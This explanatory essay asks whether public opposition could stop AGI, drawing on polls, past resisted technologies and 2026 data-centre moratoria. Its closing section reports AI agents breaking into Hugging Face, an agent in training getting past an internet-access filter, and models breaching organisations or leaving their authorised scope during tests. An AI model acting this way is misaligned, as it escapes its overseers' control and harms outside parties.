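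Americans are more united against giving AI certain roles. Quinnipiac asked them to imagine an AI tool proven more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on it alone, and 81% wanted both the AI and a human. Eighty percent would be unwilling to take a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor. These results fit an aversion to being dominated better than an aversion to artificial minds, since many of the same people are happy to have the AI work for them.

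### A fixed trait, or one that needs a trigger

American opinion has also changed much faster than human nature could. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

| Date of survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
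| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase happened in less than eight months. Pew changed the question slightly after 2021, but the surveys before and after the jump used the same wording, so the change didn't cause it. The averages since then don't show how the trend differs by age. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) says that concern rose mainly in the first two years among people aged 30 and over, but is still growing among younger adults.

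Other polls show different trends. In the Gallup series that Semafor describes, attitudes improved for two years before the share of people who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in 2026. Quinnipiac's figure rose by 11 points in a year when Pew's hardly moved. An inborn trait can't by itself explain any of these changes, or why Italians are three times as likely as South Koreans to be mainly concerned. Whatever else causes these differences can presumably reduce opposition as well as increase it.

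A defender can reply that an inborn disposition may need a trigger, as the laboratory monkeys' fear of snakes did. People might have a dormant aversion to artificial minds that appears only when a machine starts to act as if it has a mind. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, just before the jump in Pew's figures. A trigger would also explain why people in the richest countries, where AI arrived first, are generally the most pessimistic about it, and why Diana found the same implicit preference in two cultures that gave different answers on a questionnaire.

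This is a good reply because it fits the American trend about as well as the alternative does. If people's opinions follow the news about jobs, cheating and fraud, we would also expect a jump after ChatGPT. The reply fits South Korea less well, since South Koreans who have heard the most about AI are the most excited. But this isn't decisive, because enthusiasts presumably seek out news about AI.

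The defender could go further and say that chatbots are too weak to trigger the aversion, and that only a real AGI would. That may be true, but then no current poll supports the claim, and the claim can't justify confidence now that people will refuse AGI.

If chatbots are enough to trigger a shared disposition to oppose AI, the two explanations lead to different predictions. Pollsters could test these by asking Pew's question every year in the same countries, plus China, and recording how much each person uses AI. If the disposition is shared, concern in Nigeria, India and South Korea should rise towards American levels as AI use reaches American levels, even in countries where jobs are plentiful and people trust the government. If concern stayed low for ten years in several countries where nearly everyone used AI, the disposition would be either missing or too weak to produce a worldwide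 refusal.

Researchers could get an answer sooner with an experiment. They could ask random samples of people in several countries whether their government should forbid AGI, after telling half of each sample to assume that it had passed independent safety tests and that nobody would lose income because of it. If opposition fell sharply in that half, people were objecting to what AGI might do to them. If large majorities in Lagos, Seoul, Shanghai and Chicago still wanted it forbidden, that would be the best evidence so far that people object to artificial minds as such.

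## Judging whether resistance stops a technology: past cases

Even if most people in every country wanted AGI forbidden, somebody would still have to stop its developers. Opponents of other technologies have tried to stop development many times. Some people conclude from these attempts that nobody can hold back a useful invention for long, while others point to inventions that nobody ever built.

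### The view that technology can't be stopped

Technological determinism is the view that technologies develop by their own logic, regardless of what societies choose. If this is true, the refusal argument fails at its third step, because no amount of opposition could restrain every capable developer. According to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), most scholars now think that social choices shape technology, but politicians and computer scientists still talk about AI as a force from outside society. Molnar (2026), in *The World Is Already Resisting AI*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling AI "the next step in a long unfolding exponential curve of technological progress".

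People who believe a technology is inevitable may help make it so. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized. The letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, although Germany never made a sustained effort to build one. An AI company that assumes a rival will build AGI anyway has a similar reason to build it first.

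In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes a more careful idea, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Bostrom accepts that history could have gone differently, and that the Industrial Revolution might have happened elsewhere or not at all. But he thinks that as instruments and general knowledge improve, even a neglected technology becomes so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

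The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular machines. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, but engineers didn't build a working version until 1991. By then nobody needed it, because electronic computers had been calculating automatically for decades.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg mentions Babbage's machine and Leonardo da Vinci's idea for a helicopter, which others made work centuries later. Such examples are weak evidence for the conjecture, since we remember Leonardo's helicopter partly because helicopters exist. No example of a suppressed technology can refute it either, because the conjecture has no deadline. A technology that governments had suppressed for 300 years could still appear in the next decade.

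Bostrom says the conjecture would be false if people could develop some important technology but never did, even though research continued. According to the refusal argument, this will happen with AGI, so anyone who uses the conjecture against that argument assumes the point in dispute. The conjecture and the argument may even be compatible, since Bostrom adds that people may obtain a capability without using it, and Sandberg counts a capability as achieved if a civilisation could have it when it wanted. A society that knew how to build AGI and always declined would fit that description. But it would have to keep declining, and Sandberg warns that the desire to go ahead may belong to just one person or a small group.

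### Lists of technologies that people gave up

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, held back or abandoned a technology, though he says many need much more analysis. He describes some of them in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

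AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the project has investigated: solar geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It estimates that, for COVID-19 alone, avoiding such trials led to the loss of $1 trillion to $10 trillion in value and 100,000 to a million lives.

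These cases refute the strong form of determinism. Maas finds that treaties, public pressure and worries about risk sometimes made governments give up weapons they had reason to want.

Many of Maas's cases aren't examples of restraint. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for about 5,000 years because nobody had thought of it. Maas says electric cars lost ground in the early twentieth century because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but electric cars' batteries were also heavy and gave them a short range. DARPA's programme had fallen well short of its goals by the time the agency dropped it. Some famous bans may hardly have existed. Sandberg reports little evidence that the Ottoman Empire had a comprehensive ban on printing, though people often say it banned printing for 300 years.

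Even from a list that contained only real cases, we couldn't work out how often resistance succeeds. We would also need to know how many technologies people have tried to stop, and nobody has counted those. Suppose 100 of Maas's cases are real victories for opponents. Resistance would have worked half the time if people had seriously resisted 200 technologies, but only 2% of the time if they had resisted 5,000.

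Maas argues that his list is probably too short because unbuilt technologies end up in footnotes, and historians may wrongly conclude that one was never feasible when someone chose not to build it. That seems right, but people forget failed resistance too. Few remember that Canada banned margarine from 1886 until 1949, largely to please the dairy industry, or that members of the US Congress once tried to outlaw the gramophone. Since we lack a fair sample, it is more useful to compare a few cases closely and ask why they ended differently.

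### In vitro fertilisation and human cloning

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, is the hardest case for defenders of the refusal argument. Much of the opposition came from repugnance at making people artificially. The Catholic Church condemned IVF, and Leon Kass, an American physician and philosopher, argued in the early 1970s that it was an unethical experiment on a child who couldn't consent. Some scientists feared that the babies would be deformed.

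In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who were developing in vitro fertilisation (IVF). They carried on with private money, and in July 1978 Louise Brown, the first "test-tube baby", was born healthy. Soon afterwards a Gallup poll found that most Americans approved of the procedure. The US government declined to pay for IVF research but didn't forbid IVF, and private clinics opened. More than ten million people have now been born through IVF.

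Opponents of IVF could deny Edwards and Steptoe one source of money, but they couldn't stop a willing hospital and donor from replacing it. The work was also easy to do discreetly in an ordinary clinic, and infertile couples badly wanted it. After a healthy baby was born, people were much less afraid that IVF would cause deformities.

Human reproductive cloning provoked the same feelings, but so far those feelings have prevailed. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Kass then published the essay *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, which argued that our horror at cloning people reflects an insight we can't fully put into words. Dozens of countries have since outlawed reproductive cloning, and large majorities of Americans still tell pollsters that it is morally wrong. There is no confirmed case of a cloned human being.

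A defender of the refusal argument can fairly cite human reproductive cloning as a case where moral disgust has lasted nearly thirty years. The bans are incomplete, since the United States has no federal law against it, only laws in some states. Cloning a human is probably feasible, because Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. A cloning laboratory would, if anything, be easier to hide than a nuclear reactor, so the risk of being detected doesn't explain the absence of cloning either.

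Sandberg offers a simpler explanation, that hardly anyone wants human cloning. IVF already lets most couples who might have considered cloning have a child who is genetically related to both of them. Cloning is also risky. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a doctor who tried cloning on women at that success rate would face prison or ruin for very little profit. Repugnance toward cloning therefore hasn't been tested against strong demand. If cloning were the only way for millions of people to have children, the bans might not have lasted, just as the opposition to IVF didn't.

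### Genetically modified crops

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops won in one large market and lost in most of the others. Environmental groups led the campaign in Europe in the late 1990s. Many consumers joined them, having recently learned that eating beef could give them a fatal brain disease, even though officials had assured them it was safe. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and farmers there still grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize.

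European governments could refuse to approve GM crops and supermarkets could refuse to buy them, so a seed company that wanted European customers had to satisfy both. But neither could stop farmers in the United States, Brazil or Argentina, who now plant GM crops on tens of millions of hectares. In the late 1990s, before Brazil had legalised GM soya, farmers in the south planted seed smuggled in from Argentina. Anyone could see the fields, but only a test could show that the soya was modified. The government eventually gave in and legalised the crop.

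European voters don't want GM crops in their own fields, but European farmers import millions of tonnes of GM soya to feed their animals. A country that banned AGI might similarly buy drugs or software that an AGI had designed elsewhere.

The opponents had some success, and a large market's refusal can influence other countries. In 2002, during a food shortage, Zambia turned down GM maize sent as aid, partly for fear of losing exports to Europe. Sandberg thinks that regional restrictions have strongly limited the spread and development of GM crops. But limiting a technology's spread is much easier than ensuring that nobody has it.

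### The Luddites

The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816, were defending their wages and skills. They had used machines all their lives, although people now often use "Luddite" to mean someone who hates technology. Stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire objected to employers who used wide knitting frames to make cheap, shoddy goods. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand, attacked frames that did the same job with far fewer workers. Some of the Luddites also tried petitioning Parliament.

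Parliament could have blocked the machines, but it acted against the Luddites instead. In 1812 it made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the textile districts. The machines were valuable to their owners and impossible to hide in large, noisy mills, which helped the Luddites find them but also helped the army guard them. Some mill owners put off buying machines, but their competitors in safer districts had good reason not to wait.

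Farm labourers had more success in 1830, when they destroyed hundreds of threshing machines in southern England. In some districts, farmers went back to threshing by hand for years. The machines had saved these farmers little money, because labour was cheap and they had to support unemployed workers through local taxes anyway. The resistance lasted longer where owners had less to lose by giving in. It still didn't spread to the rest of the world, and nearly all grain is now threshed by machine.

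### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most often by spraying tiny particles into the upper atmosphere. It is one of the best cases for the refusal argument. No country has tried it, even though AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that it would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring the world benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

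Until 2006, scientists published only one or two papers a year on solar geoengineering. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, published an essay that broke the taboo on the subject, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Most climate scientists remained opposed, which made research hard to fund. *Why do actors oppose the development and use of solar Geoengineering technologies* identifies eight reasons that governments, campaigners and academics give for their opposition. Some are practical, such as the fear that countries would stop cutting their emissions. Others come closer to moral repugnance, such as the belief that geoengineering would violate the integrity of the Earth.

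Harvard's SCoPEx project shows how opponents can stop an experiment. The project was meant to measure how particles behave in the stratosphere, according to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*. The researchers planned to begin in 2021 with a flight in Sweden that would only test their equipment. The Harvard Crimson reports that the head of the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, wrote to criticise the project, and that an advisory committee chose to consult people in Sweden before making a recommendation about the flight. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

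It is still unclear why Harvard's geoengineering experiment ended. *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment* (Harvey, 2024) attributes the lack of field tests to environmentalists and Indigenous residents. But Frank Keutsch, the lead researcher, told reporters in remarks published by Scientific American that it was time to pursue other avenues of research. If the reason is this hard to establish for a recent experiment, we should be careful with one-line explanations of why a weapon was abandoned in the 1950s.

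In 2024 a city council alone stopped a test in Alameda, California, where researchers were spraying sea salt from a retired aircraft carrier, according to Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024). The journalist Josh Marcus says in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that residents were angry because nobody had consulted them.

The trillions of dollars at stake make this restraint look more impressive than it is. Most of the benefit would go to other countries. AI Impacts puts a large country's own net gain at around $10 billion a year, at most 1% of the total. That country would also take the blame for any drought that followed, and Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, notes that climate models disagree about whether rainfall would rise or fall in some regions. A government acting only in its own interest might well decide to wait. AI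 Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* similarly concedes that the lack of deployment isn't surprising while the costs of warming are still fairly low, but says the lack of research is harder to explain.

The restraint is also weakening. The start-up Stardust Solutions has raised $60 million, and IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reports that the company planned outdoor tests from April 2026. The UN's biodiversity convention discourages large-scale geoengineering but doesn't explicitly prohibit small commercial experiments. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a summit on intervening in the climate, which Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) calls a "coming out party" for the field. *Von Mikroplastik in der Luft bis zum Strahlenschutz mit Pilzen* (2026) reports that a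 student balloon took off from northern Sweden the same month, carrying an experiment on how chalk dust changes sunlight in the stratosphere.

Opponents haven't given up. Church (2026), who campaigns against geoengineering, reports in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* that the Council of the European Union called in April for a moratorium on deployment, and that African ministers and some Pacific island states support a lasting ban. Opponents may succeed, but the taboo on research was strongest when hardly anyone thought the technology was necessary, and it has weakened as warming has got worse.

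### When resistance has worked

The five cases can be set side by side:

| Technology | Who could veto it | Value to its developers | How visible the work was | Did rivals go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF | Each funder or hospital, but only for itself | High | Low | Yes |
| Human reproductive cloning | National governments | Low | Low before a birth | No confirmed case |
| GM crops | European governments and supermarkets | High | Moderate | Yes, outside Europe |
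| Solar geoengineering | Funders, universities and local authorities | Modest so far | Low for small tests, high for deployment | Start-ups have begun, but no country has |
| Textile machines | Parliament, which backed the owners | High | High | Yes |

The technology's value to its developers matches the outcomes more closely than any other factor. Someone went ahead in the cases where that value was high, but nobody has yet done so on any scale where it was low or modest. Five chosen cases can't prove a rule, but Sandberg reaches similar conclusions from a longer list. He finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties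 are involved. None of the bans he examined was completely effective.

Visibility makes work easier to stop only if someone with power wants to stop it. Everyone could see the textile mills, but the government, which controlled the soldiers, sided with the owners.

Many decision-makers can also help opponents if the developer needs permission from all of them. Suppose five bodies each have an independent 50% chance of refusing. A developer who needs all five to agree has about a 3% chance of going ahead (0.5⁵), while one who needs only one of them has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵). SCoPEx resembled the first developer, because its researchers needed money, a university's approval and a place to launch. Edwards and Steptoe were more like the second, because when the Medical Research Council refused to fund them, they needed only one other source of money.

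Opponents can also make a technology less valuable by limiting how much of it gets built. Many technologies get cheaper by a constant fraction each time the total amount built doubles. If that fraction is 20%, five doublings cut the cost to about a third of the original. AI Impacts says that nuclear power followed this pattern until around 1970, when public opposition and regulation slowed construction. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn how to build reactors cheaply, so reactors stayed expensive and fewer people wanted them.

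Regulators had little reason to relax the rules. AI Impacts notes that people blame officials for approving something that goes wrong but seldom thank them for approving something useful. It thinks an established norm can be even stronger. A drug company that had defied medical ethics by infecting volunteers with COVID-19 might not have survived the scandal. But norms are often local. Italy banned nuclear power, while neighboring France came to rely on it.

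In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), the Harvard scholar Calestous Juma studied about 600 years of resistance to new technologies, from coffee to GM crops. He concluded that people usually oppose a technology because they expect to lose income, a way of life or power, especially if they think the gains will go to a few others, and rarely just because it is new. American musicians went on strike against the record companies in 1942 because recordings were replacing live bands. They went back to work after the companies agreed to pay into a fund for musicians, and the companies kept making recordings.

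If Juma is right, developers can often end resistance by sharing the gains. In *Resistance to New Technology* (1995), a collection on nuclear power, computing and biotechnology, the editor and social psychologist Martin Bauer compares resistance to pain, which is a sign that something is wrong and makes the body change what it is doing. Developers who pay attention to resistance may end up with a better technology. In 1990, for example, Britain set up a licensing system for IVF clinics and banned research on embryos more than 14 days old, and these limits helped make the rest acceptable. Resistance can therefore change a technology in ways that help it survive, which counts against expecting opposition to AGI to end in its abolition.

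### What this suggests about AGI

Some features of AGI would make it easier to stop than IVF or GM seeds. At present, companies train their most capable AI systems in data centres too large to build in secret near a town. These data centres depend on advanced chips from a handful of manufacturers, and one Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce them. If chip production required every firm in that chain to cooperate, one determined government could slow everyone down. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI continues to need large facilities and equipment that inspectors can track.

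AGI could also threaten more people's incomes and status than any technology in Juma's book. The croppers were a few thousand skilled men with no vote, whereas lawyers, programmers and civil servants are numerous and well connected, and some write the laws. Developers might find it hard to compensate so many people, although they would have more to share if AGI were as productive as they hope.

A defender of the refusal argument could also say that specialised AI systems might leave little demand for AGI, as IVF did for cloning. If separate programs could design drugs, drive lorries and translate contracts, people might lose little from a ban on a machine that did everything. But companies have so far found it convenient to sell one general system for many purposes, and each improvement to it brings them closer to AGI, whether or not their customers want that.

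The main difficulty is that developers expect AGI to be extremely valuable and expect to keep much of the value. AI Impacts thinks developers will capture AI's benefits more easily than those of nuclear power or geoengineering, and mentions Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. Maas notes that past restraint was easier when a project had a long, uncertain path and nothing to sell along the way. AI companies can sell each version. He also says that restraint was easier when a single institution controlled the technology, whereas several companies and at least two powerful states are pursuing advanced AI.

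Opponents of AI have also missed the stage at which the taboo on geoengineering worked. Scientists could discourage geoengineering research when it produced only one or two papers a year, but AI already employs a great many researchers whose careers depend on it. Training an AI is also hard to detect. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may look from the outside like one updating a search engine, whereas the construction of a nuclear reactor soon becomes obvious.

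AGI development may not stay visible either. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict the export of strong encryption, but it largely failed because people could copy the code and send it anywhere. Once someone has built an AI system, people can copy its files too, and better methods may reduce the computing power needed to build another. AGI would then be less like a reactor and more like the "lightweight" technologies that Sandberg thinks bans can't contain.

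Nuclear weapons seem to be the best evidence that resistance can stop a valuable technology. They are very valuable to a state that fears invasion, yet most of the states that considered building them gave up. Sandberg attributes this to political pressure, more than law, and to the difficulty of obtaining the materials. A similar combination might keep most countries from getting AGI. But nine states have nuclear weapons, and every state that gave up its programme did so when another state already had the bomb or was trying to build it.

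Opponents of nuclear power have prevented hundreds of reactors and count each one as a success, even though more than 400 are running. Opponents of AGI who prevented hundreds of projects would still fail if one developer built it, because the refusal argument requires that AGI is never built.

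## Measuring what opposition to AI has stopped so far

During 2026, American towns rejected data centres, two states suspended permits for them, and two leading AI companies interrupted their own training. The effects of protests are harder to see than the protests themselves, so it helps to record, for each action, what stopped, for how long, whether the work moved elsewhere, and what reason people gave.

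Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) describes a February council meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey, where more than 300 people packed into a room built for 80 and the council voted down a data centre. An activist told the crowd outside that it was time to build "communities, not data centers". The proposed building was 27,000 square feet, which is small for the industry. The council blocked it indefinitely by removing data centres from the site's permitted uses and restoring a planned park. The decision did not reduce AI development if the developer simply found another town.

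### Local votes and moratoria

By 4 November, the day after the midterm elections, American voters had decided 47 local measures on data centres, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control. Some voters approved new restrictions, and others rejected proposals that would have encouraged building. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, takes the figures from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics.

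The measures varied in force. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) lists outright bans, temporary pauses, limits on energy use, requirements for a public vote before construction, and advisory measures, which urge officials to act but don't stop anything by themselves.

The 47 measures also came from places where somebody cared enough to put data centres on the ballot. In Ohio, where 21 municipalities held votes, a campaign group helped many of them draft the wording. Towns that are content with their data centres have less reason to vote on them, so the 46 out of 47 result overstates how united the country is. National polls, however, also find that most Americans don't want a data centre nearby.

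Some local governments have restricted data centers when they had no pending project to block. Boise, Idaho, approved a moratorium on "mega data centers" a week after the election, although nobody had applied to build one there. Independence County, Arkansas, has a pause that runs through 2031, also without a proposal, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). These rules may keep developers from applying, but there is no way to count the applications they prevent.

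### New York and Texas

On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for centres that draw 50 megawatts or more, roughly the electricity use of 40,000 American homes. Her office's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers* says the state will lift the pause once it finishes writing its standards. The order exempts applications that officials had already judged complete.

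New York's one-year moratorium on large data centres probably covers a 500-megawatt project in Genesee County, according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). But the state hadn't been a destination for the largest centres, as the Associated Press notes in KIRO 7's *New York won't build big data centers for a year*. Trade groups warned that companies would invest elsewhere, and if they are right, the order will mostly change where the computers are.

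Hochul's other decisions don't suggest that she wants to stop AI. According to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026), she helped to found Empire AI, a state research programme with a large supercomputer in Buffalo. The legislature has passed a stricter moratorium, which would apply at 20 megawatts and above. She had neither signed nor vetoed it by 23 November, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026), and has until the end of the year to decide.

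Texas matters more, because companies are building some of the largest centres there. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre that wanted to connect to the state's grid, and paused new connections until the audit was finished. On 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving data centre permits as well. HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that the regulator began approving permits again in mid-November, after hearing that the grid operator had finished collecting information on local effects. The grid operator wasn't due to report its findings until 10 December.

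The permit pause lasted about eight weeks, and environmental groups noticed in October that some construction permits were still getting through. The first permit after the restart seems to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The industry had never seemed very worried. In August, Cobler (2026) reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics* that industry leaders praised the audit, while policy experts doubted that it would slow anything down.

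Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised to pause data centres until legislators pass stricter laws. She takes office in January, so Texas may soon have a longer moratorium than the one it has just relaxed.

Other states have done less. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. In Illinois, a bill to regulate data centres' use of water and energy stalled for the second time this year, according to CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026).

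### Aurora, and what a withdrawal means

On 23 November the mayor of Aurora, Colorado, told a council meeting that Vantage Data Centers had abandoned a 500-megawatt project after months of protest. It would have been the largest announced data centre in the state. The same evening the council voted unanimously to stop reviewing new applications until 30 September 2027 or until it adopts permanent rules, whichever comes first. In August it had rejected a six-month pause.

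OutFront Magazine (2026) reports that residents then learned that Microsoft had applied, hours before the moratorium took effect, to build another data centre in the area. It would be about 385,000 square feet, a quarter the size of the one they had just defeated. The moratorium also leaves land in the east of the city open to data centres. One resident said, "This patchwork approach is not working."

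A pause that exempts earlier applications gives developers a reason to apply before it starts. So it is best to record the two events in Aurora separately, as one large project withdrawn and one smaller project proposed.

Developers who withdraw a data centre plan can sometimes revive it. In Brighton, developers dropped a plan for eight buildings without saying why, and they or anyone else can apply for the site again, according to The Brockovich Report's *Another One Bites The Dust... (& Another One...)*. Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026) reports that Amazon gave up a 122-acre site in Loudoun County, Virginia, for which it had paid $427 million, and promised never to build data centres there. The promise covers only that site, in a county with more than 200 data centres.

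### How long a local ban can last

American law makes a permanent local ban on data centers difficult. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) argues that such a ban would "almost certainly be doomed to failure", because a town generally can't use zoning to prohibit a lawful use of land entirely. A pause is more likely to survive a legal challenge if it is short and the town uses the time to write rules. Courts often seem to regard about 12 months as reasonable. A developer who has already spent heavily on construction has a stronger case than one who has only bought the land.

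The article is written for developers, and it notes that there is little case law on data centres so far. Developers have sued Hill County in Texas and the cities of Urbana, Ohio, and Eagan, Minnesota, and the results may prove the article wrong. If it is right, Independence County's pause through 2031 is at risk, and so are the outright bans that voters approved in November. Most local moratoria are less ambitious. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) describes them as mostly pauses while officials write standards.

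### Adding up the cancelled projects

Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that at least $260 billion of American data-centre investment was cancelled that year after sustained local opposition, half of it in July, August and September. Other trackers count different things. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* combines projects that opponents blocked with those they only delayed, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the spring. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) cites Relae's count of projects that stopped because of community pushback.

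| Count | Months of 2026 | What it includes | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| TechSpot | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| McLaren (Relae) | July to September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | July to September | Cancelled | not given | about $130 billion |

Heatmap's figure for the summer is twice Relae's, so neither is precise. The rows shouldn't be added together, because a project that opponents delayed in March might have gone ahead by June or been cancelled in August. Journalists sometimes describe delayed projects as stopped. Jefferson Public Radio, for example, says that towns "stopped the construction" of $130 billion of AI infrastructure in the first quarter, but that total includes delayed projects.

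Heatmap thinks its own figure is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost and the figure omits some projects stalled by the Texas and New York pauses. But cancellations can overstate the loss of computing power. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that would-be customers have asked the Texas grid for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the most it has ever supplied. The head of the state's utility commission expects that much of this demand will never arrive. Texas now makes applicants disclose duplicate requests. If a company applies in three towns but needs only one site, opponents can block two of the applications without reducing the computing power it builds.

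For comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from 2025, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. By October, Heatmap put the expected spending of the largest technology companies at more than $800 billion. We can't subtract the $260 billion from either figure, because cancelled projects would have spread their costs over several years, while the companies' totals cover one year and include sites abroad. But the companies clearly didn't cut spending in response to the opposition.

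Electricity use may be a better measure of what gets built. Goldman Sachs expects American data centres to need 66 gigawatts in 2027, up from 31 in 2025, according to the Swedish report *Motståndet mot datacenter växer* from Dagens PS. The bank also expects only about 60% of the capacity planned for next year to open on time. Local opposition is one cause of the delays, along with shortages of power and equipment.

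Other countries have similar disputes. Scotland has frozen planning permission for the largest new data centres, and protests in one district of Seoul had lasted 172 days by mid-August, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*. South Korea's leaders had made AI data centres a national investment priority in June.

### Pauses inside the AI companies

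Town councils can block a new data center, but they have no say over what a company trains in the ones it already has. The companies made those decisions in 2026, mostly after their systems had done something alarming.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its September post *Path to Astra* says that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, stayed on hold until 28 August.

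A broader pause followed within a month. On 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

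Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses come closer to supporting the refusal argument than any vote on a data centre does, because they restrained developers with a great deal to gain. But each company chose its own pause and could end it. Rivals didn't wait, and Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. A shelved model also still exists, so its makers can fix it or learn from it. The companies said they paused because they couldn't yet control their systems well enough, and that reason would disappear if they learned how.

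Some people in the industry want everyone to slow down together. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a slowdown of a year or two. His September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes outside evaluators inside the companies, a coordinated pace of progress across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

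A letter from AI company employees has a similar title, *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing a technology means continuing to develop it. If a slowdown delayed every developer by two years, and the expert panel's median date for AGI moved by the same amount, that date would change from 2050 to 2052.

### The president's refusal to brake

Only the federal government could impose a slowdown on every American company, and President Trump has ruled that out. In late September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

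In October he urged developers to respond to opposition to data centres by paying communities a "dividend", and to "get them built", as Freedom Bunker reports. Payments of this kind have ended other resistance to technology, such as the American musicians' strike against recordings.

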